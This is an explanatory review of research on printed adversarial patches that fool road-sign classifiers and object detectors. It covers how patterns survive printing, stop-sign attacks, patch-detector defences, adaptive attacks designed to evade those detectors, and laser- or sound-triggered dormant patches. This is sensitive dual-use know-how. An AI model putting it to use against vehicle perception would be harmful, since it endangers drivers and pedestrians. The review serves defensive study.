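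A car can also misread a sign instead of missing it. ENISA describes a test in which black tape slightly lengthened the middle line of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85. A fallback for missing signs would not help there, because the car still detects a sign.

These replies show what an attacker could gain from a pattern that fools only machines, but not that anyone wants it enough to do the extra work, or that such patterns work reliably on cars whose software the attacker has never seen. Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument when someone just wants a stop sign gone, because a vandal can remove it. Their argument applies less well to other objects. For example, there is no equally simple way to hide a parked lorry from a car while the lorry still blocks the road.

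## Do adversarial patterns still work after printing?

Printed adversarial patterns can fool image-recognition models, but they usually work less often and under fewer viewing conditions than the same patterns pasted digitally into photographs. This is because printers and cameras change the pattern.

### From file to photograph

A printer mixes a few inks on paper, so it cannot reproduce every colour in an image file, and it shifts many of the others. The light on the sign changes the colours again. Black is 0 and white is 255 in the file, but in a photograph taken on a dull day, black ink might come out at 40 and white paper at 160, which reduces the contrast from 255 to 120. In strong sunlight, the brightest areas can exceed what the sensor can record, so they all come out at 255 and any differences between them are lost.

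Distance determines how many pixels the pattern occupies. For an object facing the camera, the width in pixels is

n = f·w / z

where w is the object's real width, z is its distance and f is the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sticker 30 cm wide spans 60 pixels at 10 m and 20 pixels at 30 m. If the sticker is turned 60 degrees away from the camera, its width halves again, to 10 pixels at 30 m.

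Each pixel records the average brightness of the area it covers. Suppose the sticker has vertical black and white stripes, each 5 mm wide. At 10 m a pixel covers 5 mm, so if the stripes line up with the pixels, the camera records 0, 255, 0, 255. At 20 m a pixel covers 10 mm, which is always half black and half white, so the sticker looks plain grey. At 30 m a pixel covers three stripes, and the values alternate between 85 and 170. Stripes 6 cm wide would remain clear at all three distances, since each one spans four pixels even at 30 m.

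Real cameras lose more detail than this. Poor focus and motion blur neighbouring pixels together, the sensor adds noise, and compression discards fine detail first. Many detectors also shrink the frame before processing it. If a detector reduces the frame to a third of its width, the sticker at 30 m is left with about seven pixels.

### Printed pictures and moving cars

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how well subtle adversarial changes survive being printed and photographed. They altered photographs without doing anything to help the changes survive, then printed them on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out the pictures and ran the image classifier Inception v3 on them.

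Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, changes every pixel once:

X′ = X + ε·sign(∇J)

The attack turns the original picture X into an altered one, X′, by moving each pixel ε brightness levels in the direction that raises the model's error J. The gradient ∇J shows whether that means brightening or darkening the pixel. With ε at 16 out of 255, the model correctly labelled 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of the photographs of their printouts, so printing barely weakened the attack. It correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed originals.

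A subtler attack took many small steps towards the label that the model had scored lowest. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the image files, but accuracy on photographs of the printouts was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for the photographed originals.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly again after printing and photographing. It was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the subtler one. When they repeated the test using only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence, the rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 87.5% for the subtler one. They suggest that the subtler method achieves high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values, which a camera does not preserve.

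In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that cars are protected because their cameras see a sign from many distances and angles as they approach. They photographed stop signs from a car, made versions that were adversarial to the object detector YOLO, and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the small signs from 0.5 m and 1.5 m to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres away. For an attack that used repeated small steps, the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that stopped working, rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances and would get most frames right.

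The evidence for that conclusion was thin. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 m, so there were few detections for an attack to suppress. One pattern, designed against a sign classifier, worked better from further away, probably because its details were coarser. It cut detections to 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 m and to 23% at 1.5 m. Distance can make a pattern ineffective if its details are too fine, but it does not weaken every pattern.

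Lu and colleagues also had not tested any patterns designed to work at several distances. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to design such a pattern. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

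E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the original picture or surface, and x′ is the altered one.
- t is one transformation, such as a ten-degree rotation combined with slightly dimmer light, and t(x′) is the image that reaches the model after it.
- T is the whole range of transformations the attacker prepares for, with a probability for each.
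- E is the average over random draws from T.
- y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to it.
- d is the visible difference between the altered and original versions under the same transformation.
- λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern.

The first term of the objective rewards patterns that produce the wrong label, and the second penalises conspicuous ones. The computer cannot check every possible view, so at each step it samples a random batch of views, calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change for each view, and averages those changes.

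Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in software on 1,000 pictures, which they rescaled, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees, lightened or darkened, and covered with noise. On average, the model gave the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of the altered versions of each picture. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make the model label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many sides, the model labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. The model also labelled a baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59 out of 100 photographs.

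A pattern that must work from many views generally has to be more visible. Suppose that brightening one dot by one level raises the score for the wrong label by 4 points in a near view but lowers it by 3 points in a far view. An attacker who needs only the near view gains 4 points per level, while one who needs both views gains an average of 0.5 points and has to change the dot by eight levels to gain 4. A broad shape that gains 2 points in both views is a better choice for the second attacker, though it is easier to notice. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. Their 3D objects, which had to work from every side, needed a change per pixel about a hundred times as large as their flat pictures did.

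The method also isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. For the printed turtle and baseball, the longest camera distance in T was only 1.2 times the shortest. When a car approaches a sign from 30 m to 10 m, the longest distance is three times the shortest.

Some adversarial changes can still work after printing even when they are very hard to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the print-and-photograph test with changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Its attack computed the model's error from photographs of the printouts, which tailored the pattern to that printer and camera. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test used six pictures, which the researchers printed as flat squares and cropped out of 113 photographs. A pattern for a road sign also has to work across distances, angles and weather, often on a camera that the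 attacker does not have.

### The dispute over stop signs

The best-known test on road signs used an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the later version of *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They also averaged over many views, but they combined simulated changes with real photographs of a stop sign from different distances and angles, because simulation alone might miss physical effects. They confined the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti or stickers.

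RP2 also includes a printability penalty, called the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ Π |c − p|

Here c is a colour in the pattern and p is a colour the printer can produce. For each c, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern to give the penalty. A colour that matches a printable one adds nothing, because one of its distances is zero. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A dot at 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty, while a pure white dot at 1.0 adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The penalty pushes the pattern towards colours that the printer can reproduce roughly as designed.

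Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 m and 12 m away. Their classifier, which distinguished 17 kinds of American sign, labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every picture. They then filmed the sign from a car that started about 75 m away and drove at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, whereas it labeled an unaltered sign correctly in every sampled frame. A design that imitated graffiti lettering succeeded in only two thirds of the stationary tests.

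These results answered the doubt about distance and angle, at least for a classifier, which only labels a sign that has already been found in the image. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. When they used random, less precise crops, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on average.

In a reply, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

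- A careful crop, resized to a standard 32 × 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle.
- A detector draws its own boxes, often inaccurately, so the pattern has to work wherever it falls within the box.
- A detector can use the surroundings of the sign, which the crop removes.
- At such a low resolution, an attacker may need to change fewer pixels.

The reply showed that an attack's success rate against a classifier is a poor guide to whether it will fool a car, which has to find the sign first. It was weaker evidence that detectors are safe, because the stickers had been designed for a different model. The test therefore measured how well the attack transferred between models as well as the difference between classifiers and detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

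Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, designed patterns that covered a whole stop sign, averaging over frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs. When they pasted their first pattern into video frames, the Faster R-CNN detector found the sign in 1 frame out of 110. When they printed it and drove past, the detector found it in 121 frames out of 185, or 65%, slightly more often than a real sign nearby. Only their most extreme pattern had a clear effect in print. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 37% of frames and the real one in 74%. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign mostly failed to fool the detector, even when pasted into video frames.

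Blurring the image slightly, by shrinking and re-enlarging it, worked as a defence against subtle attacks designed for a single image, restoring every detection in a test of ten. It barely affected the bolder patterns that worked across many views, whether pasted or printed. This makes sense because a pattern that still works at a distance already tolerates a loss of detail.

### Stickers that hid a sign from a detector

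In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, a detector that divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 1,805. To hide a stop sign, the pattern must keep the "stop sign" score of every box below the detection threshold, so the adapted RP2 lowers the highest of these scores at each step. It also moves and rotates the sign at random while designing the pattern, because early patterns failed when the sign appeared elsewhere in the image.

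The other change was a smoothness penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring dots:

TV = Σ |δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j)| + |δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j)|

Here δ(i, j) is the value of the pattern in row i and column j. A row with the values 0, 255, 0, 255 has three jumps of 255, totalling 765. The row 0, 0, 255, 255 contains the same amount of black and white but has only one jump, so its total is 255. The penalty is therefore lower for broad shapes, which remain visible when a distant camera averages nearby parts of the pattern into a single pixel. Eykholt and colleagues found that their earlier patterns were pixelated and became less effective with distance, and that smoother ones worked from further away.

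They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. They designed the patterns without using Faster R-CNN, so its results measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
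| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

This showed that a printed pattern can hide a sign from a standard detector. Every attack was weaker outdoors, and transfer weakened most. The videos also started only 9 m from the sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop even under hard braking, so it should have reacted to the sign before the point where filming began. From further away, the pattern would have covered fewer pixels. Eykholt and colleagues reported that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could erase the details of the pattern while leaving the sign's shape and colour recognisable. They tested only detectors, and production cars have further stages that an attack must get past.

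They also tried an appearing attack, with stickers on a wall and a cupboard that were meant to be detected as stop signs. Within about 3 m, YOLO v2 detected false signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary.

### How well pasted patches predict printed ones

Printing and filming patches takes time, so most researchers paste them into images instead. *REAP* measured how much the result depends on the quality of the pasting. The simple test put a drawn sign with a patch at a random place on a background photograph, while the realistic test matched each patch to a photograph of a real sign. The table shows how often a patch made a detector miss or mislabel a sign that it had recognised without the patch. The small patch was about 25 cm square, and the large one was two rectangles of about 25 × 50 cm.

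| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test made small patches appear about twice as successful as they were. The error was much smaller for large patches, but two rectangles of that size cover much of a sign.

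Lighting mattered more than perspective. *REAP* models it as αP + β, where P is a colour value in the patch, α adjusts contrast and β adjusts brightness. For the sign photographed on a dull day, with black at 40 and white at 160, α would be about 0.47 and β 40. Without this adjustment, the attack succeeded 23 percentage points more often against YOLOF and 14 points more often against Faster R-CNN. But Kurakin and colleagues found that changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few adversarial images, while blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80–90% for some methods. The findings probably differ because Kurakin and colleagues adjusted the whole picture. A patch pasted in without adjustment keeps its full contrast while everything around it is dull, an advantage a printed sticker would not have.

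Even the realistic version is a simulation, which its designers checked against 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a real patch. It therefore shows how much crude digital pasting differs from careful pasting, but not how much careful pasting differs from a printed patch.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, a study from Graz University of Technology, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh compared printed patches with patches pasted into images digitally. They placed a printed patch beside a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and other objects indoors, changed the angle, brightness and colour of the light, and then imitated each change in software. Pasted and printed patches responded similarly to rotation, although the pasted one was stronger. Both still worked when turned away from the camera by up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working when rotated more than about 20 degrees in their own plane,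 like a crooked picture on a wall.

Lighting produced the largest differences between printed and digitally pasted patches. The printed patch stopped working when the image was overexposed, while the pasted one worked at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's average precision (AP) was 40 with the printed patch and 14 with a pasted patch whose colours were matched to the lamp as closely as software allowed, so the simulated attack looked far more damaging than the real one. Schack and colleagues describe this as a discrepancy of up to 64%. That figure comes from the worst lighting condition in a single indoor scene, so it is not typical of roads, but it shows that a simulation can reproduce the geometry correctly and still get the colour wrong.

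Tests with digitally pasted patches can also mislead an attacker about which design will work best in print. Woo and Lee found that strips around a car worked better than a roof patch when pasted, but worse when printed. They attribute the reversal to visibility. The printed roof patch measured about 119 × 84 cm and stayed in view of the overhead camera, whereas each strip was only 20 cm wide. In the physical tests, the roof patch cut the detector's objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Woo and Lee also simulated weather during the design to try to make the patches more robust, but this did not reliably help and sometimes made them worse. Adding more transformations is useful only if they resemble the conditions in which the patch will be used.

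Some of a printed patch's effect may not depend on its pattern. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested naturalistic patches on a small stop sign in front of a stationary research vehicle and compared them with plain white and black squares of the same size. At 0.30 m, the detector's confidence in the clean sign was 0.78. Large naturalistic patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36, but the plain squares lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27, so most of the drop may have come from covering the sign. At 0.60 m, a large black square lowered confidence more than any of the adversarial patches did.

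The small patches give better evidence that the pattern itself matters. At 0.30 m, small plain squares did not lower confidence, while small naturalistic patches lowered it by 0.13 to 0.22. At 0.38 m that effect almost disappeared, and at 0.90 m even the large naturalistic patches changed confidence by at most about 0.01.

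## Can patch detectors also catch printed patches?

The patterns that survive printing best have broad shapes and strong contrast, which may also make them easier for a patch detector to spot. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) called this a critical unanswered question and built the first public collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in everyday places to study it.

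### Sixty patches and twenty photographers

Braunegg and colleagues designed 60 patches for appearing attacks, which are intended to make an object detector detect something that isn't there, such as an apple, a cat or a person. They made one round and one square patch for each of ten objects and each of three detectors. They used expectation over transformation so the patches would work from many views, and printed them about 25 cm wide on matte card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers each photographed three patches with their phones in at least five public places, varying the distance, angle and lighting. In the resulting 1,011 photographs, the patch generally fills about 2% of the picture.

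The table shows how often a detector reported an object where the patch was. Each row covers only the patches designed for that detector, first pasted into photographs and then printed.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

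Printing explains only part of the drop, because most of the printed patches also filled much less of the picture than the pasted ones, which filled 5% to 25%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the intended object appeared for 7% of the pasted patches and 15% of the printed ones. But the share of patches for which any object appeared was still lower after printing, at 41% compared with 80% for pasted patches.

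The rates for "any object" may also overstate the pattern's effect. Round patches often led to detections of frisbees and doughnuts, and square ones to detections of televisions and books. A plain coloured disc might sometimes do the same, but Braunegg and colleagues do not report trying one.

### Finding the printed patches

Braunegg and colleagues then trained a patch detector without using any printed patches. They pasted adversarial patches into ordinary photographs from COCO, trained a Faster R-CNN model to find both the patches and everyday objects, and ran it on 873 of the APRICOT photographs. It found the printed patches with an AP of 94.3, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

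For comparison, Braunegg and colleagues trained the same kind of model on patches of random noise that had never fooled anything, and it scored 93.6. The shape, colours and busy texture of the card were therefore enough for detection, and training on adversarial patterns was hardly necessary. This helps a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, but it also means that the detector may flag a harmless poster. Most of its confident false alarms were colourful objects with a lot of texture. They expected that an attacker could probably evade the detector by giving a patch more natural colours and textures, or by designing the patch against the detector.

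Models that also learned to recognize everyday objects did much better. Those trained to find only patches scored 73.9 with adversarial examples and 47.8 with random noise, apparently because they mistook more ordinary things for patches.

They also tried methods that need no examples of patches. One repeatedly switched off a random half of the signals in a late layer of the object detector and checked whether the label changed. Labels changed more often for false objects caused by patches than for other detections. Another method, like NutNet, flagged areas that an autoencoder reconstructed badly. It found many patches but also flagged foliage, which would be a serious problem beside a road.

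Liu and colleagues used the same photographs to test SAC, which finds patches and blacks them out. They drew pixel-level outlines of the patches, trained SAC on 873 of the photographs and tested it on the remaining 138, which show six other patches. SAC cut the rate at which an object detector reported the intended false object from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. The result is encouraging, but the patches had little effect even without SAC because Liu and colleagues ran them against a model the patches were not designed for.

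### A benchmark of eleven defences

Most designers of patch detectors choose their own test patches, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each one to 1,000 photographs. For hiding attacks, they pasted a patch onto every person and measured how well the object detector still found people. Two of the defences were certified, meaning they guarantee protection under strict assumptions about the patch, so the team tested them separately.

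The table gives the results for the other nine defences against hiding attacks. The lowest score is for the hardest combination of patch and object detector. The last column, from the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, shows how each defence affects pictures without patches.

| Defence | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | Average AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
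| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| Gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

The PAD defence finds regions that do not belong with their surroundings, using Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides a picture into objects. Adyolo is a version of the YOLO object detector with an extra class for patches. Zmask looks for places where a patch causes unusually strong activity inside the object detector.

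Without a defence, the average score with patches was 30.7. The best three defences raised it to about 76, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Zheng and colleagues also report separate results for five kinds of patch, including some weak ones. On those five, the average score is about 52 without a defence and 75 to 76 with the same three defences. The defences therefore help a great deal, but the gain is closer to 24 points than 45. Their scores are still well below the 92.7 that the object detectors reached on pictures without patches.

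NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the object detector best, even though its outlines were only average. A defence can miss the edge of a patch and still remove enough of the pattern to stop the patch from working. NutNet and gradient smoothing also tend to remove too much because they mistake background for patches, which helps explain why they lower the score on clean pictures.

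Zheng and colleagues' supplement also tests a patch for an appearing attack, designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person where there is none. Across six object detectors, PAD and NutNet eliminated the false detections, and NAPGuard eliminated nearly all of them. Adyolo made no useful difference because it also classified the patch as a person. Because only one patch was tested, the result shows only that some defences built against hiding attacks can also stop an appearing attack.

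### The same defences on printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro. The 540 frames covered distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, five levels of light and a wide range of angles. Defences that had done well on pasted patches generally also did well on printed ones. Gradient smoothing and NAPGuard, for example, removed the effect of a printed patch against several backgrounds.

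PAD was the exception. It was among the best defences on pasted patches, but several others overtook it on printed ones. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too. In a car, this would be dangerous because the defence itself would hide pedestrians. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving vehicle.

The patches were less effective at greater distances, and the score for detecting people rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at 9 m. The defences worked better in brighter light. They did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. This matters for road signs because they face approaching drivers.

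This and APRICOT are the best evidence on the strong version of the claim, and they count against it as a general rule. Printing a patch does not by itself get it past a patch detector, even one trained only on pasted patches.

The evidence is less direct for cars because the benchmark's targets were all pedestrians and its only camera was a phone. A car at 50 km/h covers 9 m in about two thirds of a second, so a sign-recognition system has to work at several times that distance, where both the pattern and the clues that reveal it occupy fewer pixels. Zheng and colleagues leave tests of patches printed on clothes and cars to future work.

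### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Naturalistic patches are the obvious way to avoid a patch detector that looks for busy, colourful squares. The benchmark includes two kinds, GNAP and DM-NAP, which both use an image generator to search for a picture of a dog that also fools the object detector. The table compares them with T-SEA, an attack whose patches don't have to look natural. The figures are the object detector's AP for finding people, so lower scores mean a more successful attack.

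| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| GNAP (dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

The defences added few points against the dog pictures, and SAC added almost none, but the dog pictures had also done much less damage. If the score without any patch is about 93, T-SEA lowered the object detector's score by 56 points and DM-NAP lowered it by about 21. NAPGuard recovered roughly three quarters of the loss from T-SEA but only an eighth of the loss from DM-NAP, while PAD recovered nearly two thirds of both. Some patch detectors are therefore worse at finding naturalistic patches, but the raw gains make this weakness look more general than it is.

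The best patch for an attacker therefore depends on the defence. With no defence, T-SEA is far more damaging than either dog patch. Against NAPGuard, the DM-NAP dog patch does slightly more harm than T-SEA because the defence barely reduces its effect.

Wu and colleagues, who built NAPGuard to look for fine detail, thought naturalistic patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues disagree. They measured the amount of fine and coarse detail in each kind of patch and found little difference between naturalistic patches and the others.

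Their explanation is that detectors struggle with patches unlike those they were trained on. They compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how different two sets of pictures are in the features that an image model extracts. Among patches designed against Faster R-CNN, three kinds with no natural appearance were 57 to 75 apart. The naturalistic patches were 138 to 173 away from those three and from each other. A detector trained on those three kinds has therefore seen little that resembles a naturalistic patch, such as one that looks like a dog.

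If that is right, training on a wider variety of patches should help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on part of their own collection, its score against DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7. Retraining also helped against patches left out of the training. Against one of these, AdvCloak, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, though Adyolo's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

An exception in the supplement also fits the explanation. One unnatural-looking patch, made with the TC-EGA method to attack YOLOv2, was unusually far from the others and evaded both NAPGuard and Adyolo.

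The explanation is less convincing for NutNet and DIFFender, which look for anything that doesn't fit with clean photographs. In the Faster R-CNN comparison, the naturalistic patches were further from clean photographs than the other patches, so these two defences should have found them more easily. But NutNet recovered a smaller share of the loss from the dog pictures than from T-SEA, and DIFFender made the result for GNAP worse.

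### Patches designed against the detector

If a patch detector gives a score that an adaptive attacker can compute, the attack can lower that score at the same time as the object detector's confidence. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

S + μD

where S is the object detector's confidence in the sign, D is the patch detector's confidence that a patch is present, and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to concealment.

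Two invented designs show how μ affects the attacker's choice. Design A lowers the confidence in a stop sign to 0.1, but the patch detector detects the patch with confidence 0.9. Design B lowers the sign's confidence to 0.4, and the patch detector's confidence is 0.2. When μ is 0, the attacker ignores the patch detector and prefers A, which has the lower total, 0.1 against 0.4. When μ is 1, the totals are 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so the attacker prefers B. If both systems discard detections with confidence below 0.5, B also achieves the attacker's goal, because the car detects neither the sign nor the patch.

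Zheng and colleagues attacked Adyolo and NAPGuard in roughly this way. For five defences whose designers had already published adaptive attacks, including SAC, Jedi and NutNet, they reused those attacks. They conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but the defences differed:

- SAC was easy to bypass.
- Gradient smoothing was also vulnerable, because an attacker can make a patch smoother without losing much of its effect.
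- Jedi and Zmask held up better, because suppressing the features they look for also weakens the attack.
- DIFFender resisted better than NutNet, because the randomness in its diffusion model makes it harder to design a patch against it.
- PAD was largely unaffected.

The result for SAC conflicts with that of its designers, Liu and colleagues, who found that an adaptive attack barely lowered the score. Zheng and colleagues used the same attack, so the difference probably comes from the patches and images. Liu and colleagues had trained SAC on patches much like those in their test, but in the benchmark SAC missed many patches even when they weren't designed to evade it.

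An attacker normally calculates how each pixel affects the detector's score, but the way PAD uses Segment Anything prevents this. Zheng and colleagues instead tried to make the patch match its surroundings. This indirect attack failed, which shows that PAD is difficult to attack, but a better method might still succeed.

### Patches that wait for a signal

A patch can also avoid detection by having no effect most of the time. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *TPatch* that an ordinary adversarial patch affects every car that passes, so a car with a good patch detector could discover it before the intended victim arrives. Their patch stays harmless until sound waves disturb the camera's image stabilisation and blur the picture in a particular way. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the same motive but trigger their patch with a laser, which puts a coloured stripe across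 the image.

Zhu and colleagues tested TPatch on closed roads, with a phone mounted on a small autonomous vehicle. When the attacker knew the object detector, the patch hid a stop sign in 100% of frames and created a false one in 86.4%. These figures come from the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each video of about 300, so they are not averages over the whole approach. The same blur without a patch hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames, which shows that the effect came mostly from the pattern. Driving over different roads rarely triggered the patch by accident.

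L-HAWK's headline success rate is 91.9% with the attacker's equipment 50 m from the car, compared with 59% for TPatch at 7 m. In L-HAWK's moving tests, the patch itself was never more than 15 m from the car. The 91.9% comes from the best 50 frames, which is less than two seconds of video. Over the best 150 frames, with a known object detector, L-HAWK still hid signs in 98% of frames on average, but it created false ones in only 44%. With the car moving at 50 km/h, it hid signs in 84% of all frames and created false ones in 52%. The laser probably helps hide signs directly, since its green light distorts the red of a stop sign.

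Liu and colleagues ran three patch detectors, SentiNet, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser, on the L-HAWK patches. The detectors flagged 2.5% to 4.7% of the dormant patches and 99% to 100% of the activated ones.

The dormant patches probably escaped because these three methods look for a small area with too much influence on the model's output, and the patch has no such influence until the signal arrives. A detector that relies on appearance, such as NAPGuard or the one trained for APRICOT, might detect the strange pattern, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. Zhu and colleagues tested only defences that compress, blur or otherwise alter the picture. These weakened TPatch somewhat but also reduced the object detector's normal performance.

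The trigger therefore hides the patch from other people's cars much better than from the victim's. Suppose that road authorities remove any sign that a passing car flags. If ten cars pass a dormant patch and each has an independent 4.7% chance of flagging it, the chance that none of them does is 0.953¹⁰, or about 62%. The first car would almost certainly flag an ordinary patch that each car has a 99% chance of detecting. Once the signal activates the patch, the victim's detector is very likely to flag it, provided it works fast enough. Liu and colleagues doubt that these three detectors are fast enough, because they need heavy computation.

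### Edge patches and newer detectors

A patch may also need to go unnoticed by people. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) design patches that follow the rim of a traffic sign and leave its numbers and symbols uncovered. They match the patch to the sign's colours, texture and level of detail so that drivers are less likely to notice it. They report success rates of up to 90% and say that printed versions still worked at different distances and angles.

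That figure is for sign classifiers, so it is weak evidence of whether a car would detect the sign. The patches are also designed to escape human notice, which is a different task from evading software. Matching the level of detail may help with both, since gradient smoothing and NAPGuard rely on fine detail. The thin shape could also help, because SAC's shape completion looks for squares and NAPGuard draws rectangular boxes, so a box around a rim would cover the entire sign. NAPGuard scored only 1 to 5 points lower on the round, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped patches in the benchmark's supplement than on square ones, but the supplement has nothing like a narrow band around a sign.

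Detectors have also improved on familiar patches. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted ten known patches onto photographs and trained simple classifiers to tell the altered pictures from clean ones. The best classifier used features from VGG16, an older image-recognition network, and was right 98% to 100% of the time on patches seen in training. Features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, generalised better to unfamiliar patches.

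Such accuracy is less impressive on a road than in a test set with equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, because almost every frame on a road is clean, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Kumar and Agarwal also examined image noise, which cameras produce in poor light. Their patches cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, another image classifier, from 76.1% to 29.8%, and adding noise reduced it to between 1.6% and 3.4%. The noise alone may explain part of that further drop. But with noise added, the patches' success rate at producing the label the attacker wanted also rose from 46% to about 78%, which random noise would be unlikely to cause by itself. Kumar and Agarwal pasted all of these patches with software, so the study is better evidence of how detectors handle new patterns than of how they handle printing.

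### Strength, robustness and concealment

To succeed against a system with a patch detector, a printed patch must fool the object detector, still work when captured by the camera, and look ordinary enough to avoid detection.

Robust patches are easier for some detectors to find and harder for others. They need broad shapes and bright contrasts, which people notice easily and which helped the APRICOT detector. But they also tend to have smooth patterns, without the abrupt changes that gradient smoothing uses to detect patches. Zheng and colleagues note that most current attacks already include a penalty for rough patterns.

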